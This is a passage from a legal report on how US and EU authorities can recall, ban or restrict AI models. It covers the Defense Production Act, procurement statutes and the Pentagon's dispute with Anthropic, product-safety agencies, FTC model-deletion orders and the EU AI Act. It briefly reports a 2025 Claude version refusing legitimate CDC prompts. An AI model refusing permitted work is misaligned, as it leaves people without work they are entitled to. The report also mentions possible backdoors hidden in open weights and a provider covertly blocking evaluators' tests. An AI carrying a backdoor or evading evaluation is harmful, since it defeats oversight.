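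Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the campaign. British and American government testers found that K3 was significantly less capable at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In his letter to Lutnick on 29 July, Cotton instead stressed that developers might hide backdoors in open weights, and he warned that audits give only limited assurance. The backdoor risk matters legally because it would be the main one left if an American company ran the model on its own servers. Two of the Kaspersky findings, on data collection and hostile updates, would mostly not apply in that case.

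American technology companies were divided. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir were among the backers of a 24 July letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. These companies have a commercial stake because they sell chips, cloud services and software to businesses that want cheap models.

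In August, the White House completed a framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration's firmest step has been a ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies, which became public in October (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). Private companies can still use the model.

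### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 applies to American companies even if they have no foreign connection. Congress passed it during the Korean War to let the government direct private industry for the national defence, a term that now covers many kinds of emergency. Under Title I, the President can move government orders to the front of the queue, make companies accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary.

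In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic to gain wider use of Claude, rather than to have it recalled. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Claude without the contract terms that ruled out its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the law arguably favoured the government if it demanded the same model on new terms, because the Act's allocation power is broad. The government would have a weaker case for demanding that Anthropic retrain Claude, because the Act does not clearly let it order a product that a company doesn't make.

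The statute is even less suited to stopping a product. A priority order requires a buyer, and an allocation decides who gets something. Title I also bars the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to the national defence. A model that anyone can subscribe to is hardly scarce, although the computing power it runs on might be.

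LawAI describes a way around this for developing new models. The government could allocate chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order other companies to put different work first. To take a deployed model offline, it could in principle order the provider to use all its servers for defence work, leaving none for the public. LawAI calls its approach to new models "unprecedentedly aggressive", and a court would probably ask whether the government really wanted the computing power.

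A court would have little history to guide it. LawAI says no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, while Rozenshtein counts the redirection of masks and vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic as a use of Title I's broader powers. In either case, the government wanted more of a product or wanted it sent elsewhere.

The Act could still support a recall in other ways. A priority order could keep a model running for a hospital or a cyber-defence team while other customers lost access. Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. The Biden administration used that power to ask developers about their safety tests and who possessed their weights. Answers about who held the weights would show officials which cloud partners had to act. Title VII also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the President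 has approved, so several developers could agree to pause comparable models together without losing customers to one another.

Congress has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act. Most of it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. An August draft of a stopgap funding law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension, and the President signed the stopgap in early September. The administration was still using the Act in October to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

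### The wartime communications power

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the emergency power closest to an off switch. Paragraph (c) lets the President close or take over radio stations once he has proclaimed a war or national emergency. It also covers any device that emits radio waves within a certain frequency range and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", because Congress was worried about signals that could guide enemy aircraft. Paragraph (d) covers facilities for wire communication, but only during a war or the threat of one.

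LawAI notes that the definition of a device could arguably cover most computers and data centres, since electronic equipment emits some radio waves. The navigation requirement strains that reading, and LawAI thinks the government is unlikely to try it. Lawfare, a legal publication, considered whether the DPA, IEEPA or the Communications Act could be used to make developers submit models for vetting, and dismissed the last two "fairly easily".

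Section 606 does not distinguish between American and foreign models, but it applies to equipment, not software. An order to close a data centre would also shut down everything else running there, which could include hospital records and payment systems. The provider could move the model to another site unless the President closed that one too.

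## US procurement law

The US government also buys AI models, and it can stop buying them without an emergency or foreign threat. It can end its own contracts, order its agencies to stop using a product, and bar contractors from using that product in government work. These measures withdraw a model only from government use, so the public can keep using it. Anthropic continued to sell Claude to businesses and individuals after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026.

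### Ordinary contract powers

An agency that no longer wants a model can usually stop paying for it. Standard federal contracts let the government terminate them for its own convenience, without having to find that the product is dangerous. An agency can also block an app or website on its own computers under its IT policy.

Officials normally have to suspend or debar a company to shut it out of future contracts across the government, and the company gets notice and a chance to respond. A contractor may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason. That rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard chatbot subscription.

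### The supply-chain statutes

Congress has also passed two laws aimed at suppliers that might sabotage government systems. It passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 out of concern that suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gave similar powers to the rest of the executive branch, mainly through 41 U.S.C. §§ 4713 and 1323.

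| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | 41 U.S.C. § 1323 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Defense Secretary | The head of any agency, for that agency's purchases | Homeland Security, Defense or the intelligence director, on the advice of an interagency council |
| What the order does | Excludes a supplier from sensitive military and intelligence systems | Excludes a supplier from a purchase or a class of purchases | Excludes a supplier from purchases, or removes its products from agency systems |
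| Risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product | As in § 4713 |
| Findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, after the agency's purchasing and information chiefs report a significant risk | The council must explain the risk and why less intrusive measures would not do |
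| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance; Congress must receive an explanation | 30 days to respond, but in an urgent case the agency can act first | 30 days to respond |
| Subcontracts | Covered, for those systems | Covered; the agency can tell a contractor to exclude the supplier | Covered, through clauses in federal contracts |
| Appeal | An ordinary lawsuit in a federal district court | A petition to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) within 60 days | As in § 4713 |

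A removal order under section 1323 comes closest to a recall, because it applies to products that agencies already have. Lawfare notes that FASCSA can exclude a supplier from potentially all federal contracts. Against Anthropic, Hegseth relied on the other two provisions, which let him act alone, rather than on section 1323.

### The dispute over military use

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not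 reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

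On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal documents followed on 4 March, when Anthropic received two letters, one under each statute. Quartz (2026) reports that the Pentagon had never before used the label against an American company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that its conduct in the press had become "increasingly hostile". Two days after the memo, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were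 "very close" to a deal.

### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, because the two statutes have different routes of appeal. The courts reached opposite results.

- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the President's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, and the section 3252 designation. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.
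- 8 April: The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.
- 27 August: Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.
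- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one.

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. In her view, section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found procedural faults: Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although Pentagon rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

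The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk under FASCSA, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges rejected the retaliation claim. They took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail.

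The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference, since FASCSA covers manipulation by "any person" and does not mention adversaries. The judges were also concerned with different kinds of failure. In Lin's case the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch off a model already running on military systems, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. A model can also fail because its training makes it refuse a task, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

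The risk of refusals is a good reason to test a model carefully or buy a different one, but a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a potential saboteur, particularly since the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the designation on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the Washington majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe different threats.

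On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, whether or not they have shown any hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice FASCSA requires. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies.

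### How agencies and contractors removed Claude

Civilian agencies cut off access to Anthropic's models within days of the President's post. The General Services Administration suspended them on USAi, a platform it runs for other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. They could act quickly because staff reached Claude through systems the agencies controlled.

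Agencies found it harder to identify where other products and projects depended on Claude. State Department officials received instructions to "strip them out as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, then told staff to work out what depended on it and look for alternatives. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. Agencies were drawing up inventories during the removal. If they had done so beforehand, they would have known what was about to stop working.

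The Pentagon allowed more time. On 5 March its chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told officials to write the ban into current and future contracts. The Pentagon also had to do the removal itself, because Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after handing it over to the department or a main contractor. For recall purposes, a copy of Claude on a military network therefore resembles an open-weight model, since only whoever runs it can take it out of use. Any replacement must first pass security tests and evaluations.

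Contractors had the least guidance. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members did not know which rules applied when work done with Claude's help was already part of a product. The section 3252 regulations cover equipment that a contract requires, or that a contractor needs to a significant extent to perform the contract, but not equipment the contractor acquires incidentally. They probably would not cover a contractor that used Claude only to write its own job advertisements. It is less clear whether they would cover one that delivered military software written partly by Claude, because the product contains the model's output but not the model.

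Lin's March injunction did not end this uncertainty, because contractors still had duties under section 4713, as the law firm A&O Shearman warned. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling has increased uncertainty for contractors.

Replacing Anthropic's models was possible but expensive for some. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work for the FDA. Other companies had to re-engineer the products they sold to the government.

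The government also made exceptions in practice. In April, after Lin's injunction, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let other agencies use it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was defending Anthropic's exclusion in court at the time.

### Bans on DeepSeek

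Governments have responded to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek mostly by banning it from official devices. Texas banned it from state government devices on 31 January 2025, within days of it becoming popular worldwide. On 4 February, Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. The US federal ban became public only in October 2026.

The main reason for these bans is the fear that the app sends official data to China, where the state could obtain it. The bans are easier to carry out than the order against Claude, which the Pentagon had built into classified systems. An IT department can block an app and a website in an afternoon if little official work depends on them.

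A ban on DeepSeek can have a gap that a ban on Claude does not, because DeepSeek's weights are open. A ban that names only DeepSeek's app and website would not stop an agency or contractor from running downloaded weights on its own servers or buying an American product built on them. A broader ban would need contractors to disclose which models their products contain. Under either ban, government employees could still use DeepSeek on their own phones unless another rule stopped them.

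### Can lost government business force a wider withdrawal?

In theory, a buyer as large as the US government could push a model out of the wider market. Contractors may not want to maintain separate tools for federal and other work, and a provider might withdraw or change its model to keep their business.

The Anthropic case offers some support for this. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the government's measures. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-linked clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. These are the company's own figures, given in support of its lawsuit, but the government did not rebut them.

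But Anthropic neither withdrew Claude nor dropped its two restrictions. The government argued from the company's growing revenue and valuation that the label had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures by then. All of them were in force together for only about three weeks. The section 4713 designation, however, has stayed in force since March, and Anthropic has since released new models and prepared to sell shares to the public. Losing Pentagon business alone was evidently not enough to make it withdraw Claude.

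Federal agencies began removing Kaspersky software in 2017, but private customers could still buy it until a separate Commerce Department ban in 2024.

Hegseth's ban on any commercial activity with Anthropic could have had a much greater effect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military and offer Claude through their cloud services. If the ban had forced them to choose and they had kept their military contracts, Anthropic could have lost much of the computing power that Claude runs on, and the public might have lost access to Claude without any recall order. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of Hegseth's announcement.

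Congress could authorise something similar. A 2018 law on Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers generally bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses their equipment as a substantial part of its systems, even for work unrelated to the government. A similar law aimed at an AI model would pressure most large American companies to stop using it. People and businesses without federal contracts could still use the model as long as the provider found somewhere to run it. The export order of June 2026, by contrast, cut off every customer within hours.

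## US product safety and consumer protection law

Three federal agencies can order safety recalls that might involve AI: the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for household goods, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for vehicles, and the FDA for medical devices. Their powers are much better suited to products that contain an AI model than to the model itself. For example, a toymaker might have to recall a talking bear while the model behind its voice stays on sale to everyone else. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models, but only in cases about how the companies handled personal data.

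### Household products and the word "article"

The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. The Act does not define "article". A chatbot on a website may not count as one, because the customer never receives an object.

The most relevant court ruling, *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC*, concerns a different statute. The International Trade Commission tried to stop ClearCorrect, a maker of dental aligners, from bringing digital models of patients' teeth into the United States over the internet, using a law on unfair imports of "articles". The Federal Circuit held that "articles" means "material things", which electronic transmissions are not. The judges split two to one (Paul, Kacedon and MacKichan, 2015, *The International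 Trade Commission Has No Authority to Prevent Infringing Digital Data*). The CPSC could argue that a safety law should be read more broadly than a trade law, but any company fighting a recall of pure software would cite this case.

Software inside a physical product is a much easier case. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), a CPSC staff report, found no statute that lets the agency regulate AI applications specifically, but concluded that products with AI built into them are within its authority. An earlier staff report, *Status Report to the Commission on the Internet of Things*, noted that a problem with software updates could make a connected product unreasonably dangerous. A toy that was safe when it left the factory could therefore become defective later.

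It is unclear whether a model on a remote server is a "component part" of the toy that calls it. If it is, the model's provider might count as a manufacturer, and the CPSC could address an order to the provider directly. But the order would presumably cover only the provider's supply of the model for that toy.

The agency's current leadership reads its powers narrowly. Feldman (2026), in *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, told a toy-industry audience that the CPSC would act on physical injuries from AI toys but is "not a content regulator". In Feldman's view, it has no authority over psychological harm, or over physical harm not caused by a product's "physical characteristics or operation". He said the agency had found no evidence of AI in toys injuring a child. Three Democratic senators had asked the agency to do more, warning in the Senate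 Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* that AI poses significant risks to children. The relevant definition in the Act refers to "personal injury" without using the word "physical", so a later chairman could try a broader reading.

### What the CPSC must do before it orders a recall

Before the CPSC can issue an order under section 15 of the Act, it must find a "substantial product hazard", meaning a defect, or a breach of a safety rule, that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. According to the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, the agency must also normally offer a formal hearing before it can order a company to stop distributing a product, warn buyers, or repair, replace or refund what it has sold. After an order, the company submits a plan for the agency to approve. The company can also challenge the order, according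 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*.

A CPSC recall case can take years. In July 2021, the agency brought a case against Amazon over faulty carbon monoxide detectors and other goods, and it issued its final order in January 2025. While a case is under way, the agency can ask a court to halt distribution, but only for 30 days at a time.

Section 12 covers emergencies, in which a product presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The CPSC can sue in a federal district court, and the judge can order a recall or any other measure needed to protect the public. Once it has sued, the agency can issue its own orders without waiting for a hearing. If the judge decides that the danger is not imminent, the agency has to rescind any order to stop distribution or warn buyers.

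Section 15 also requires companies to tell the CPSC immediately when they have information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect. For a maker of AI toys, that information could include its own conversation logs.

When the CPSC reviews a repair plan, it must consider whether the repair changes the product's "intended functionality". Switching off the chatbot in a talking toy would change it, because parents bought a toy that talks. A refund might be more suitable.

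### Vehicles

NHTSA's statute covers motor vehicles and "motor vehicle equipment", so the agency doesn't need to argue about the word "article". Such equipment includes any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally built, and parts sold later to replace or improve it. In 2016 guidance, the agency took the view that this includes software and that its powers over safety defects apply to automated driving technology as they do to brakes.

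Three sections of title 49 of the U.S. Code set out the procedure for vehicle recalls. Under § 30118, NHTSA makes an initial decision that a vehicle has a safety defect or doesn't meet a safety standard, and gives the manufacturer a chance to respond. It can then make a final decision and order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the fault. Section 30119 governs the notice. Section 30120 lets the manufacturer choose whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price, less depreciation. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must start the process without waiting for an order, and most vehicle recalls begin this way. In December 2025, for example, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles after some of them had driven past stopped school buses.

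The defect must affect the vehicle's safety. A dashboard assistant that changes the car's speed without being asked would almost certainly qualify, but one that gives bad tax advice would not. The law treats a defect in original equipment as a defect in the vehicle, so NHTSA can pursue the carmaker without deciding whether the company that supplied the model is also responsible. NHTSA probably cannot recall the same assistant when a driver uses it on a phone to get directions.

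### Medical devices

The FDA can recall software that is a medical device. A device is an instrument or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the FDA has long treated some software as a device. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition, including programs that only encourage a healthy lifestyle and some tools whose reasoning a doctor can check independently.

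A general-purpose chatbot mostly falls outside the FDA's authority over medical devices because that authority depends on a product's intended use. Millions of people ask chatbots about their symptoms, but a provider that markets its model for every kind of task can say it never intended the model for diagnosis. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement doesn't bind the FDA, which can also consider advertising and other evidence of the company's intent.

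The FDA can order the recall of a medical device under 21 U.S.C. § 360h(e). If it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it must order the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days of the order, after which the FDA can amend the order to require a recall. The FDA can act much faster than the CPSC can under section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, because the hearing comes after the order to stop distribution.

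The statute does not let the FDA order a recall from individuals, although the agency must arrange for them to be warned. That limit makes sense for a pacemaker but is strange for an app on a patient's phone, which the company could disable without touching the patient. If the app depends on the company's servers, the FDA could argue, for the first time, that each answer is a separate act of distribution, so an order to stop distribution would have the same effect as a recall.

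The FDA can order recalls of controlled substances, such as opioids, but it has no general power to order drug recalls. For most other medicines, it asks the company to recall the product and goes to court if the company refuses. It has more direct recall authority over diagnostic apps.

### One model in a toy, a car and a medical app

Suppose a developer sells access to a chatbot model through an API. A toy company uses it to control a talking, walking bear, a carmaker uses it for a voice assistant that can set the cruising speed, and a start-up uses it in an app that tells patients whether a mole looks cancerous. After an update, the model starts running the bear's motor until the battery overheats, misinterpreting spoken speeds, and reassuring patients who have melanoma.

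| Where the model is | Who could act | What the agency could order | What the order would leave in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bear | CPSC | The toy company must stop sales, warn buyers, and repair, replace or refund the bears | The model in every other product |
| Car | NHTSA | The carmaker must notify owners and remedy the defect, perhaps by removing the assistant's control over speed | The model, and possibly the assistant itself |
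| Medical app | FDA | The start-up must stop distributing the app and tell clinicians to stop using it; a recall can follow | The model, and arguably copies of the app on patients' phones |
| The developer's own chatbot and API | None of the three | Nothing | Everything |

All three companies could comply by switching to another developer's model, but the original would stay available through the API, including to a second toymaker unaware of the first one's trouble. The three agencies might also investigate the same fault separately, as a battery problem, a speed-control problem and a diagnostic problem, without examining the update that caused it.

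The developer can fix the model or cut off a customer's access, which the agencies cannot do. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had told testers how to light matches and had discussed sex. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models, while other customers kept GPT-4o. The CPSC might have struggled to order these steps because, on Feldman's reading, a burn caused by following the bear's instructions would probably fall outside the agency's authority, unless talking counts as part of the bear's "operation".

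### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has gone further than the three safety agencies by ordering companies to destroy models. This remedy, which lawyers call "algorithmic disgorgement", rests on the principle that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. Mintz (2024) traces it to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. Three later cases show how the remedy has developed.

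Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), the FTC alleged that the company had falsely promised not to apply face recognition without users' consent, and to delete users' photos when they closed their accounts. In the 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the data and, within 90 days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from users. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) regard this as the first time the FTC had required a company to delete intellectual property because of how it obtained the underlying data. Ever had closed the previous August, so app users lost nothing, but the order affected the company's remaining business, which sold face recognition under the name Paravision.

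WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered children a weight-management app called Kurbo. The FTC (2022) required WW to destroy personal information collected without proper parental consent and any "affected work product" built on unlawfully collected data. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that WW also had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, which gave the FTC more assurance than an unsworn statement but less than an inspection.

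The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged thousands of people. Under a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell its suppliers to do the same. It also accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid was a deployer, so the ban ended the technology's use in its shops but did not stop suppliers from selling other face-recognition systems elsewhere.

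A developer may train a general-purpose model on trillions of words. If even a small share of that data was collected unlawfully, the phrase "in whole or in part" in the Everalbum wording would cover the entire model. Such an order would end an API service completely. Developers have no dependable way to remove the influence of particular records from finished weights, so they might have to train a replacement.

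A court might find an FTC order to destroy a model excessive. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, based the remedy on the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", according to Mintz. Destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because of a few thousand stray records would not look well tailored. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so their cases did not test whether the remedy meets that standard.

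The remedy is a poor match for dangerous models, because a model trained entirely on lawful data could still help people write malware, while one trained on stolen photographs could be harmless. The FTC also has a broader power over "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which the benefits do not outweigh. It could try to use this power against a hazardous chatbot, but it would have to prove that the injury outweighs the model's usefulness to everyone else.

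### The FTC since 2025

The FTC has seemed less willing to order model deletion since the administration changed in January 2025. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule out any option. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, point out that the FTC's settlements with OkCupid and Disney required no deletion of any kind. The FTC has still ordered companies to delete data. In September 2025, the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) described a proposed settlement that would require a Chinese maker of toy robots to delete personal information it had unlawfully collected from children.

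The OkCupid case led to the deletion of models anyway. In 2014 the dating site gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after the settlement, Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the photos, which it had held for almost 12 years. Clarifai also told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them, according to the same article.

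In 2024, an FTC order barred the company behind Rytr, an AI writing assistant, from selling a tool for generating customer reviews. *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) reports that the agency set the order aside in December 2025 because the case unduly burdened AI innovation.

### Is AI software a "product"?

Injured people can sue even when no regulator acts. Their case is easier if the law treats the AI as a product, because manufacturers can be liable for defective products even if they were careful. If the law treats it as a service or a publication, injured people usually have to prove negligence or some other fault.

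American courts have traditionally limited product liability to physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court left open the possibility that software could be one, comparing it to a tool that might fail to do what its designer intended. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether defendants should stay in jail before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially.

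In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed the Character.AI app for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, Florida federal judge Anne Conway allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also let the mother pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. If other courts follow this reasoning, a model developer could be liable for harm caused by someone else's app.

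The distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to a language model, since its design determines what it writes. The ruling was also preliminary, and no appeals court reviewed it because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

### Withdrawal without an order

The prospect of many lawsuits for damages can lead a company to take a model or feature offline, even though such a lawsuit doesn't require it to. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while facing lawsuits from several families and questions from regulators. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when plaintiffs in several lawsuits were blaming that model for users' suicides or delusions. OpenAI said it did so because few people still chose the model, and it might well have retired GPT-4o without the lawsuits.

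Most states let their attorneys general sue over unfair or deceptive business practices and seek an injunction (a court order to stop) as well as money. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails. The attorney general accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence. Legislators can also give attorneys general more specific rules to enforce. A bill described in Retail Consumer Products Law's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) would add requirements for AI toys to Maryland's consumer protection law, including some that apply before sale.

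An injunction from one state could affect users elsewhere. To exclude minors in Florida, OpenAI would need to know which users are under 18 and in Florida. If it could not do this reliably, it might have to introduce age checks for everyone or restrict the service more widely, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A company facing similar suits in several states may prefer a single settlement with uniform terms, and could agree to withdraw a feature nationwide before any judge has decided whether the law requires it.

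## European Union law and orders in other countries

The AI Act gives the European Commission an express power to ask a provider to withdraw or recall an AI model. None of the US laws described so far contains such a power. The Commission has held it since 2 August 2026 but had not used it by early December. Governments elsewhere have acted faster against chatbots, mostly under privacy law and rules on unlawful online content. Some of their orders took effect within a day.

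### The steps from inquiry to recall

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a set of powers that escalate from asking questions to removing a model from the market. Together with the fine behind them, they form six steps:

1. Information request. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance papers.
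2. Evaluation. Under Article 92, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the papers are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.
3. Structured dialogue. The AI Office may hold formal talks with the provider about its testing and safeguards before it asks for access or for a measure.
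4. Binding commitments. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers in those talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
5. Request for measures. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
6. Fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

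The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the Commission ask for model weights, source code and hosting infrastructure during an evaluation, with as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests, because the provider might otherwise see the testers' prompts and block them before the results came out.

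The Commission does not have to take the steps in this order. Dialogue is optional, and according to the text of Article 93 on the European Commission's site, a request for measures only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation must also have raised serious and substantiated concern, but the article sets no such condition for a recall. Read literally, the article lets the Commission ask for a recall on less evidence than it needs to ask for an extra filter. A court would probably not accept that, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a recall without an evaluation would be hard to defend outside an emergency.

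### How binding a request is

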